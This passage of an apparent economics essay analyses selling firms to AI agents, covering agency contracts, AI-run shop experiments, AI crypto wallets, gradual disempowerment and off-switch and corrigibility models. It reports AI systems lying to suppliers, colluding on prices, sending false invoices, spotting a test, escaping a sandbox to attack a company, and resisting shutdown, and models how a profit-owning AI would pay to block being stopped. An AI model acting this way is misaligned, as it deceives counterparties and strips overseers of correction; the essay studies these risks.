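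Pinter also asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for a simple version of the economy. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but the more pessimistic scenarios can produce much larger losses. Pinter uses these guesses only to get a sense of the magnitudes.

In the model, an agent that values profit for its own sake would behave the same after buying the firm. A sale could change the behavior of agents that value profit for the computing it buys them. If larger claims on income doubled the weight they gave profit, the effect would be the same as halving ψ. In Pinter's example, ψ would fall from 0.023 to 0.0115, low enough that no diversion is the only possible outcome. The agents would stop misusing their firms' computers because they could now buy their own computing, but the model doesn't cover what they would do with it.

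### Businesses that AI systems have run for profit

Several organisations have told AI systems to run a business and make money. In every case people kept the profit and the power to intervene, so the results are evidence only about form (a).

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Its instructions, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it that it was "the owner of a vending machine" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In fact the system owned nothing. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the system, acted as its wholesaler.

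The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and the system replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers were staff and so qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

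Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the AI shopkeeper's loss-making weeks. The company also added a second AI system as chief executive to press the shopkeeper for profit. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found that it helped more to make the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Telling an AI system to maximise profit evidently does not make profit its main aim.

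People intervened often. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper no means of paying for things, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. An employee stopped the two systems from signing a contract that would have broken a 1958 law on onion futures. When another employee convinced the shopkeeper that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, the project's overseers took control back. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

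More recent models pursue profit much more effectively, at least in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine for a year. Andon Labs tells the model that it works for a company and that only its final bank balance counts. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the average balances from September and how the models behaved alone and in games where they competed at the same location.

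| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

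Some of the lies were profitable. Claude Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the new supplier matched the false figure. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes an earlier competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. The instructions rewarded only the balance, so we would expect this conduct from a system that took them literally. The most profitable model was honest, so high profits evidently don't require deception, but the models differ in too many ways for the table to show whether lying helps or hurts on average.

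The balances also leave out computing fees, which a real residual claimant would pay. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so subtracting them would cut Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

A simulation may not reveal how a model would handle real money. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than those in the table, finished only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from a paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

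The models have done badly with real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every model was idle most of the time, in one case for more than 40 hours in a row. A system with no dislike of work may have stopped because it ran out of ideas, even though this looks like shirking.

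In the latest results, from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
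| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. Fable's same-day funeral programmes business had the highest revenue, $338, but also the largest loss, $503. Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Three days is a short time to build a business, and the losses would be larger if they included computing costs. But for now, a residual claim on a business like these would mostly be a duty to pay for losses.

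None of these experiments compared a system that could keep the money with one that could not, so they don't show whether giving the system an account or property would have improved its work. Andon Labs has handed larger businesses to AI systems without making that comparison either. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company itself signed the lease on a Stockholm café before putting an AI system named Mona in charge.

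The experiments show how much people relied on the control they had kept. Bottleneck Labs voided the false invoices immediately and disabled the email accounts that had sent the spam. If Qwen had held the payment account as its own property, Bottleneck Labs would have had to persuade Qwen, the payment company or a court to cancel the invoices.

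## How the ability to bear losses becomes wealth and independence

Someone who buys the project from the earlier example for 50 has an equal chance of losing 50 or gaining 150 in cash. An agent with no money cannot bear that loss, so an AI system can buy a firm only if it first gets some money or someone else covers its losses.

### The best contract for an agent with no money

Suppose the agent's pay can never fall below zero. The owner pays nothing after a failure, because paying for failure would cost money and weaken the incentive. After a success, the owner pays a bonus. As before, a bonus of d adds d/20 to the agent's average pay for each unit of effort, and the next unit costs the agent e, so the owner must offer 20e to get effort e. The owner's average profit is then

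(e/20) × (200 − 20e) = 10e − e²,

which is largest when e is 5 and the bonus is 100.

| Bonus | Effort | Average revenue | Average pay | Owner's profit | Agent's pay minus cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 120 | 6 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With a bonus of 100, the agent gets 12.5 more than its effort costs. Its next-best job is worth nothing, so the whole 12.5 is an agency rent. The surplus is also 12.5 below the first-best. Raising the bonus to 120 would recover some of that loss, but the owner's revenue would rise by 10 and pay by 11, because the owner would also pay more for successes that would have happened anyway.

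In this example, competition among AI systems doesn't eliminate this rent, even though they are cheap to copy. A rival that offered to work for a bonus of 80 would choose effort 4, and the owner would earn 24 instead of 25. Rivals can bid away the rent only if they have money to offer for the job. Better monitoring would also reduce the rent, because the owner could then pay for effort directly.

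### What changes as the agent saves

An agent with savings can pay for its contract in advance. The table shows the owner's best offer if the owner has all the bargaining power and charges everything the agent has.

| Agent's savings | Bonus | Effort | Owner's profit | Agent's rent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 12.5 | 100 | 5 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 160 | 8 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
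| 50 | 200 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The agent's first 12.5 of savings only moves the rent to the owner. To charge more than that, the owner has to offer a larger bonus, which makes the agent work harder. The owner's profit doubles by the time the agent can afford the full price of 50, so owners have a financial reason to want agents who can lose money. The agent would rather hide its savings than pay 50, but any price between 25 and 37.5 would leave both at least as well off as the original bonus contract.

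Under the bonus contract, the agent can earn enough to buy the project. At effort 5 the project succeeds in one round out of four on average, and a single bonus of 100 is twice the price of 50. The agent has a 68% chance of at least one success within four rounds and a 90% chance within eight. After one success, it could buy the project, fail, and still afford to buy it again.

This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't plan ahead and that the contract stays the same. An agent that hoped to buy the project cheaply might work harder for its first bonus, and an owner who saw the agent's savings growing might start charging the agent for the job.

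It also assumes that effort costs the agent no cash. If the agent had to buy computing, it would keep only 12.5 of its average pay of 25. It would also need 100 to become the buyer, 50 for the price and 50 for the computing, so saving enough would take eight average rounds and some starting money. After buying the project for 50, it would only break even on average, so its wealth would come from the rents it earned while it was poor.

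### Gifts, guarantors and savings

An owner could give the agent 50 and then sell it the project for 50. The agent would choose first-best effort, but the gift would cancel out the price, so the owner would earn nothing and the agent would keep the whole surplus. The bonus contract would have earned the owner 25. The owner could instead lend the agent the price and ask for 100 back after a success. The agent would then keep 100 of the 200, as it does under the bonus contract, so the owner would do no better with a loan.

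A human guarantor could promise to pay the 50 if the project failed. The agent would then gain 150 from a success and lose nothing from a failure, so it would choose effort 7.5. The project would fail 62.5% of the time and cost the guarantor 31.25 on average. The agent could pay for this protection only out of its successes, and those payments would weaken its incentive further.

Like the original owner, the guarantor would bear losses that depend on effort nobody can see. A sensible guarantor would therefore ask for reports, limit what the agent may do, and insist on a right to stop it. This would bring back the monitoring that the sale was supposed to make unnecessary, but it would also keep somebody with money at stake watching the agent.

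An agent that covers losses from saved earnings needs no guarantor, and the owner still receives the price. Saved earnings are also the only one of these sources that can leave the agent with money it neither received as a favour nor owes to anyone.

### Agents that can lose only a little

Limited liability affects which risks an agent takes as well as how hard it works. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its results. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero, and it ignores any further loss, which the person it works for may have to bear.

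In their example, an assistant gains or loses points according to how satisfied the user is. It has 10 points left and one answer to give.

| Assistant's answer | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

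The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the extreme one because it can lose only 10 points. Changing the worst result from −100 to −1,000 would not affect its choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalties don't deter an agent whose losses are capped this way. The designer has to reward a safer alternative instead, and one may not exist. In this example, the designer would have to add more than 8 points for asking for detail.

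Proofs show that agents with small budgets tend to gamble when little time remains. With a long time ahead, the same agents can become too cautious, because they would lose all their later rewards if they ran out of money. An agent with a large enough budget chooses whatever is best on average. The proofs assume that the agent knows all the odds and calculates perfectly, which no human or AI shopkeeper does. But the results give owners another reason to let an agent hold more money.

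An agent's own money protects other people only if the agent has enough to pay for the damage it might cause. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an argument by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that AI companies with limited liability would often have too little. Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can split one business among many entities, each with very little capital.

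An operator might have $1 million and 100 AI-run shops, each of which could cause a $100,000 accident. If a single company held all the shops and the money, it could pay for ten accidents in full. If the operator split them into 100 companies with $10,000 each, no company could pay for more than a tenth of its own accident.

Merging the shops would not help if they all ran on the same model and one defect caused an accident in every shop. The damage would be $10 million, and the operator would still have only $1 million. Zucca argues that pooling risk fails when defects are shared, so prevention depends mainly on the model's developer, which currently bears only a small fraction of the harm. For the developer to take efficient care, it would have to bear nearly all the losses that the businesses using the model cannot pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, the developer would have to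 bear the full harm. By comparison, firms that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk.

Capital rules can also miss shared failures. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires a firm to hold enough money to stay solvent with 99.5% probability. A shared failure with a 0.2% chance can fall outside that standard, so a developer that halves the chance gets no credit. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring them to hold capital to cover that liability. The developer would then have much the same reason to monitor as the guarantor in the earlier example.

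### What money lets an AI system do

Once an AI system has savings of its own, it can begin to pay its own bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a system that could keep itself running without continuing human involvement. It would first have to break even, which means that

average revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

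Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that its developer says can run for about $1 an hour. Running for a week at that rate would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200. The figures come from different systems, so they suggest only that the margin could be thin.

Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test in which leading agents succeeded on about 2.5% of real freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Agents' ability has therefore improved quickly, but completing a project is not the same as making a profit. All 15 of the businesses that Andon Labs recently handed to AI systems lost money.

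Savings also let a system keep running without income. If it costs $1 an hour to run, $10,000 would last nearly 14 months. A system whose owner pays the bill stops when the owner stops paying, but one with savings can continue while the money lasts and its suppliers are willing to serve it.

Money can also buy human help. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which AI agents hire people for physical tasks. They worry that agents could become "capital owners" that use human labour to sustain and expand themselves. An agent that employs people also gains allies, because they would lose their wages if somebody shut it down.

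An agent with savings can turn down work. In the running example, the agent's next-best job is worth zero, so the owner can charge 50 for the owner's project. If the agent could use its savings to run its own project worth 20, it would pay at most 30. It would also reject the bonus contract, because that leaves it only 12.5.

An agent with savings can also wait longer to settle a dispute. If its bills are 10 a month, savings of 50 let it hold out for five months, but with no savings it has to settle before the next bill arrives. Being able to wait may improve the relationship as well as the agent's bargaining position, because people would have more reason to keep their promises to an agent that, unlike Luna, could afford to leave.

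An agent whose contract gives it only income, and no right to make decisions, can still use that income to buy its own computers, hire its own staff and choose its own projects. The original owner may keep full control of the firm and still have less and less control over the agent.

### Who holds the keys

AI systems can already hold money in crypto wallets. Anyone with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it, so the key often matters more than the name on the account.

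Some people consider Truth Terminal, a chatbot developed by the researcher Andy Ayrey, the first AI millionaire. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its fortune came in October 2024 from Goatseus Maximus, a crypto token created in response to its posts on X. Ayrey gave the bot only limited autonomy to post. Qu and colleagues say it also manages a wallet. However, they note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically joke currencies, which makes them vulnerable to any change in a platform's rules.

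The agent tee_hee_he came closer to having its own keys. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) explains that a sealed area of an Intel processor generated and held the credentials for the agent's X account and Ethereum wallet. No developer could act as the agent during the run. A timed release was built in to let the developers recover the credentials, so they gave up access only temporarily.

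On Spore.fun, an AI agent's survival depends on money. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent can produce two new agents when the total value of its crypto tokens reaches a threshold, which was 500,000 at the time. If the value falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes to its parent agent. People who own a parent agent's tokens vote on the purpose and character of its new agents, so human investors still have a say.

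Commercial wallets usually keep the keys away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service that stores keys in secure hardware. The agent can only request a payment, and the service checks the request against limits on the amount, the recipient and the number of payments. An agent with this kind of wallet is more like an employee with a company card than a residual claimant.

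The limits may have gaps. In August 2026, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* reported that the internet company Cloudflare had announced wallets that would give agents a balance in stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value. At the time, customers could only claim a name. The planned controls limit single payments but not sequences of them, so an agent limited to $50 a payment could spend $5,000 in 100 payments unless the software around the wallet prevented it.

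Evidence that agents can pay for their own computing is weaker. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system in which agents would bid for computing and energy with money they had earned, but it does not report any agents doing so. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) ran on shrinking budgets and found their ways of making money blocked. One of them accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. An agent this trusting could easily lose its savings to a thief.

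### Whether banks, clouds and courts can still cut it off

A rich agent still needs other people's services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy, because the agent can pay without approval but administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. Qu and colleagues agree that an agent tied to one host can be stopped completely if that host shuts it down, however much money it has. Businesses can also refuse its money. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can already pay.

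The law also gives people power over the money an AI system manages. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that under US law an AI system can manage assets but cannot own them, and that courts must attribute everything it does to a person or a company. A court can therefore order that person or company to hand over the money, but the order achieves little if only the AI system has the key.

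Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread its work across several providers and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer without eliminating them. This may be true of a small agent that stays hidden, but it is less convincing for a wealthy one, because an agent that has to hide can hardly lease a shop or sue a supplier that cheats it. Today's gatekeepers are therefore a serious obstacle for any AI system to run a large business openly.

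But people may not want to keep standing in the agent's way. A cloud provider that turns away a rich agent loses the revenue to a competitor, and shutting down an agent with hundreds of staff and suppliers would hurt all of them. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, the courts that can now take an agent's money would have to protect it. The objection holds only while people keep these powers and are willing to use them despite the losses.

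### Small rents and a growing share of wealth

An agency rent of 12.5 a round does not look dangerous, especially when the owner earns 25. The economist Robin Hanson took a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to imply that AI agents would extract enormous rents. He replied that anyone who expects AI agents to be radically worse than the agents economists have studied should have to explain why.

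In Christiano's scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents because their aims differ from people's and nobody can monitor them perfectly. Over time, even these rents give the systems more influence over the future than humans have, and some systems may eventually use that influence against people. Models of agency rents do not cover this danger because they include what an agent earns but not how it later spends the money.

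In the running example, an agent that saved its whole rent for 100 average rounds would have 1,250. An owner who earned twice as much but spent four fifths of it would have 500. Both would be richer than when they started, and none of the contracts would have been a bad deal for the owner.

The size of real AI agents' rents is an open question. The results of agency models depend heavily on details such as how noisy the performance measure is, and hardly any of the models have an agent more capable than its principal. Most also assume that courts can enforce the contract, but courts might not be able to enforce it against a very powerful AI system.

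Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control even if no AI system set out to take it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their account of "gradual disempowerment". In that account, people lose their jobs and then their role in economic decisions as AI systems become more capable than human experts. AI-generated content transforms culture, and citizens have little part in governing because AI systems run the state efficiently. Eventually institutions no longer serve human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

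*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did, the rapid production of new computers might push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax any remaining income at more than 50%. Most people might become poor and powerless, but a few human owners would stay in charge.

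The essay also asks why competition would lead AI systems to own capital, given that a human owner could let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervising it. Agency theory suggests one reason. If the AI system responds to money, the example project produces a surplus of 50 when the system has its own money at risk and 37.5 when it has none, so owners who sold to wealthy agents could do better than those who didn't. If the system already works as hard as its owner wants, this reason disappears and the essay's question remains open.

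The limited-liability model also casts doubt on the prediction that AI systems would be unable to save. Competition removes profits from agents that can bid for work, but the agent in the model, which has no money, keeps its rent even when rivals offer to do the job for less.

A government could tax the income, but a 50% tax on the buyer's revenue would leave it 100 of every 200, so its effort would fall from 10 to 5. A tax that let the buyer deduct the price it paid and its computing costs, and that refunded half of any loss, would preserve first-best effort. The public would then bear half the losses, and the tax authority would have to distinguish the computing the buyer needed for the project from the computing it bought for itself.

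Some people do not regard a shift of wealth to AI systems as a loss. In a comment on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader argued that a peaceful transfer need not be bad if AI agents deserve to control the future as human children do. But an owner could sell a firm to AI agents because the sale would produce better work, without ever considering whether they deserve that control.

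Jedlička's own objection is that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the conflicts and political movements that might slow or reverse them. Amazon's and JPMorgan's decisions to block AI agents are a small example of such resistance. Resistance is probably easier to organise while AI agents have little money, since wealthy agents could hire lawyers and lobbyists to oppose it.

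## What is lost when people give up the right to stop or correct the system

The override right is a residual control right in Grossman and Hart's sense, and people need it most for faults that no contract lists. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and broke out onto the open internet. Some 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to outside investigators, their main aim was to learn how the program scoring them worked. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. A contract might have banned break-ins, but its drafters would hardly have thought to ban the message board.

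A sale could formally leave people with the right to override the system. But a buyer has reason to want that right included in the sale, and to work around it if people keep it.

### What a stop costs the buyer

When people stop a project, an agent whose fixed wage is paid either way loses nothing, but an agent that has bought the project loses all the income still to come. The table shows the average loss for the project that earns either 200 or nothing, excluding the price of 50, which the buyer has already paid.

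| Contract | Loss if the stop comes before the work | Loss if it comes after the work but before the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 100 for success | 12.5 | 25 |
| Sale | 50 | 100 |

A buyer would therefore spend up to 100 on lawyers, hidden backups or persuasion to prevent a late stop, four times as much as an agent on the bonus contract would.

A system may resist being switched off even if it owns nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and has a reason to stay on because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs further assumptions. Staying on helps with most goals considered one at a time, but a system may have several, possibly including respect for what people want.

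Experimental evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown is mixed. In a study Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all now old, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the models stopped resisting.

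None of these models owned a firm that it could lose. If a system values money, a residual claim gives it a large stake that stopping the system would destroy. This supplies one of the assumptions that Thorstad finds missing.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. The person knows but can't explain it completely.

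Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 100 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth -150. Acting at once is worth 25 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the action only when it helps, so waiting is worth 70 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and waiting is strictly better when the robot's estimate includes both a chance of help and a chance of harm.

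People also make mistakes, but in this example waiting is still best as long as the person chooses wrongly less than 39% of the time. If the robot were 99% sure that the action would help, waiting would be best only if the error rate were below about 1.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the system estimates what a person wants from their signals. If the person is not fully rational, only an uncertain system will leave the switch alone.

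Now suppose the robot also receives an income of k whenever the action goes ahead, and values that income as much as the person's benefit. Acting at once is worth 25 + k. Waiting is worth 70 + 0.7k, because a rational person stops the action 30% of the time. The robot therefore disables the switch once k exceeds 150, which is the harm that a stop would have prevented.

| How much the robot cares about the person | How often the person chooses wrongly | Income above which it disables the switch |
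|---|---|---|
| As much as about its own income | Never | 150 |
| As much as about its own income | One time in five | 58 |
| A tenth as much | Never | 15 |
| Not at all | Never | 0 |

The last row describes an agent that works only for the residual claim. The original robot leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what people want and can learn this from their decision. A buyer already knows that it wants the firm's income. It may be unsure how to earn that income and may welcome a warning about a dishonest supplier, but it can take people's advice without letting them stop it.

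Keeping money away from a system doesn't guarantee that it will defer to people either. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is already trying to do what is best for the person, and that nobody knows how to ensure a system does this.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, add that even a perfectly helpful system may avoid the off switch when it knows things that people don't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, the average payoff is 1. If it waits only with the new type of code and runs the old type immediately, the average rises to 1.75, because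 old code does little damage on the new version. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, but an AI manager will usually know far more about its shop than the people who might close it.

### Making a system indifferent to being stopped

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible system as one that would tolerate being switched off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and ensure that any new systems it built were equally easy to correct. Soares and colleagues tried to write down goals that would produce this behaviour, but none of their attempts met every requirement.

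The simplest way to try to keep the system stoppable is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the system will use resources to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the system will use them to cause one, perhaps by doing harm until people react. For the buyer of the project, the right reward is 50 before it starts work, 100 afterwards, and nearly 200 once success is in sight. Soares and colleagues also note that a system that starts out indifferent to the button will stop being indifferent if it wins the lottery.

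Stuart Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, adjusts the reward as the system's prospects change. When someone presses the button, the system receives a correction equal to

value it expected if nobody pressed − value it expects from shutting down.

A system with this correction has no incentive to make a stop more or less likely, but it also has no incentive to preserve the stop button. If it were building a chain of shops, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that people could shut down the software in the new shops.

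The buyer can also profit by arranging its own stops. Suppose it sets up a device that presses the button whenever the project is about to fail. The project succeeds whenever the button isn't pressed, so the correction treats each stop as if it had cost the buyer 200. The buyer can count on 200 with very little work, like a shopkeeper who burns down a failing shop for the insurance.

A penalty for ignoring a stop works only while it exceeds the income the agent would lose by stopping. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of value can make disobedience always unacceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The agent would have to put obeying a stop above every other aim, but a residual claim motivates it by letting it weigh everything against money.

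In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests making shutdown an AI system's main goal and promising to shut it down in return for reasonable work. Such a system would have little use for a firm's future profits, so selling it the firm would not motivate it.

Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Thorstad points out that this makes them pass up opportunities that take time. In a small grid game, an agent can press a button to get three extra moves, enough to collect both coins, but an agent trained this way plays the shorter game about half the time. The same indifference would make a shopkeeper a poor judge of whether to sign a ten-year lease.

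### How unlikely the harm has to be

In the running project, replacing the bonus contract with a sale raises the surplus from 37.5 to 50, a gain of 12.5. Suppose the sale also ends the override right, and that with probability q the override would have prevented harm worth H. The sale is then worthwhile only if

qH < 12.5.

q has to be below about 4.2% if H is 300, and below 0.1% if H is 12,500, which is 250 times the most the project can produce. Any contract that kept the override and produced more than 37.5 would reduce the gain from a sale and lower these limits.

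The calculation assumes that the override costs nothing and that people always use it well. Suppose instead that supervision costs 2 per project, that people notice only one harmful project in five, and that they wrongly stop one harmless project in twenty after the agent has done the work. The wrong stops reduce the average surplus under the bonus contract to about 33.8, partly because an agent that expects them works slightly less. A sale would then save about 18.2, including the cost of supervision, and give up only a fifth of qH.

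| Harm (H) | Sale is worthwhile if q is below: perfect, free override | Sale is worthwhile if q is below: costly, unreliable override |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.2% | 30% |
| 1,250 | 1% | 7.3% |
| 12,500 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

An unreliable override is worth much less, and selling it may well be the better choice for moderate harms. For very large harms, the seller still has to be confident that the probability is below 1%, which is hard to establish for a fault that nobody has foreseen.

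Perez's study of real incidents suggests that people often fail to stop harmful systems. Two language models classified 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. A database of harms tends to omit those that somebody prevented, so this figure doesn't mean that an override prevents only a fifth of harms. Many of the people involved had no override to use. They usually lacked the legal authority to stop systems that caused informational, economic or social harm, and the technical means to stop AI agents and systems that caused physical harm.

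People can also stop a system that they should have left running. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

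People could reverse the order within three weeks, whether or not it was justified, whereas they may be unable to reverse the kind of harm an override is meant to prevent. But a stop can do lasting damage too. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the operators were trying to avoid.

A seller who gives up the right to override a system cannot count on the state to intervene instead. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and no American instrument written for AI gave anyone the power to halt one that was already running. The June order relied on export controls.

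### Harm to people outside the contract

A sale is first-best only for the buyer and the seller. If the harm falls on other people, like the neighbours in the earlier example, the two may agree to a sale even when qH is far above 12.5.

Legal liability can make the buyer pay for harm it causes, but only up to the buyer's wealth. Suppose the buyer has 100 left after the purchase and can spend 20 on precautions that remove a 10% chance of causing 1,250 in harm to others. The precautions would save other people 125 on average. They would save the buyer only 10 on average, because it can never pay more than 100, so it won't take them. The buyer would need wealth of more than 200 for the precautions to be worth their cost to it.

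Insurance may not close this gap. In Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986), someone considers buying $100,000 of liability cover. Seven tenths of the premium would pay for $70,000 of liability they would never bear without insurance, so buying less cover or none may be rational.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that legally requiring a minimum level of wealth or insurance can improve people's decisions but may also keep some poorer people out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance makes people more careful if insurers can observe their care, and less careful if they can't. An insurer may be no better than the owner at observing an AI agent's conduct. A human power to stop the system doesn't depend on how much the system owns.

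### Buying the right back

People might sell the override now and buy it back if they needed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the economist Ronald Coase's result that, if bargaining cost nothing, whoever valued a right most would buy it from its holder. Grossman and Hart make a similar assumption about renegotiation. If this assumption always held, people would buy the right back before the harm occurred, and the break-even calculation would no longer apply.

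Suppose people learn, before the buyer starts work, that the project will cause harm worth 1,250. The buyer would accept any payment above the 50 it would give up by stopping, and people would pay up to 1,250 to stop it. If they split the difference, people pay 650. This prevents the harm, but they pay 13 times the 50 they received for the firm.

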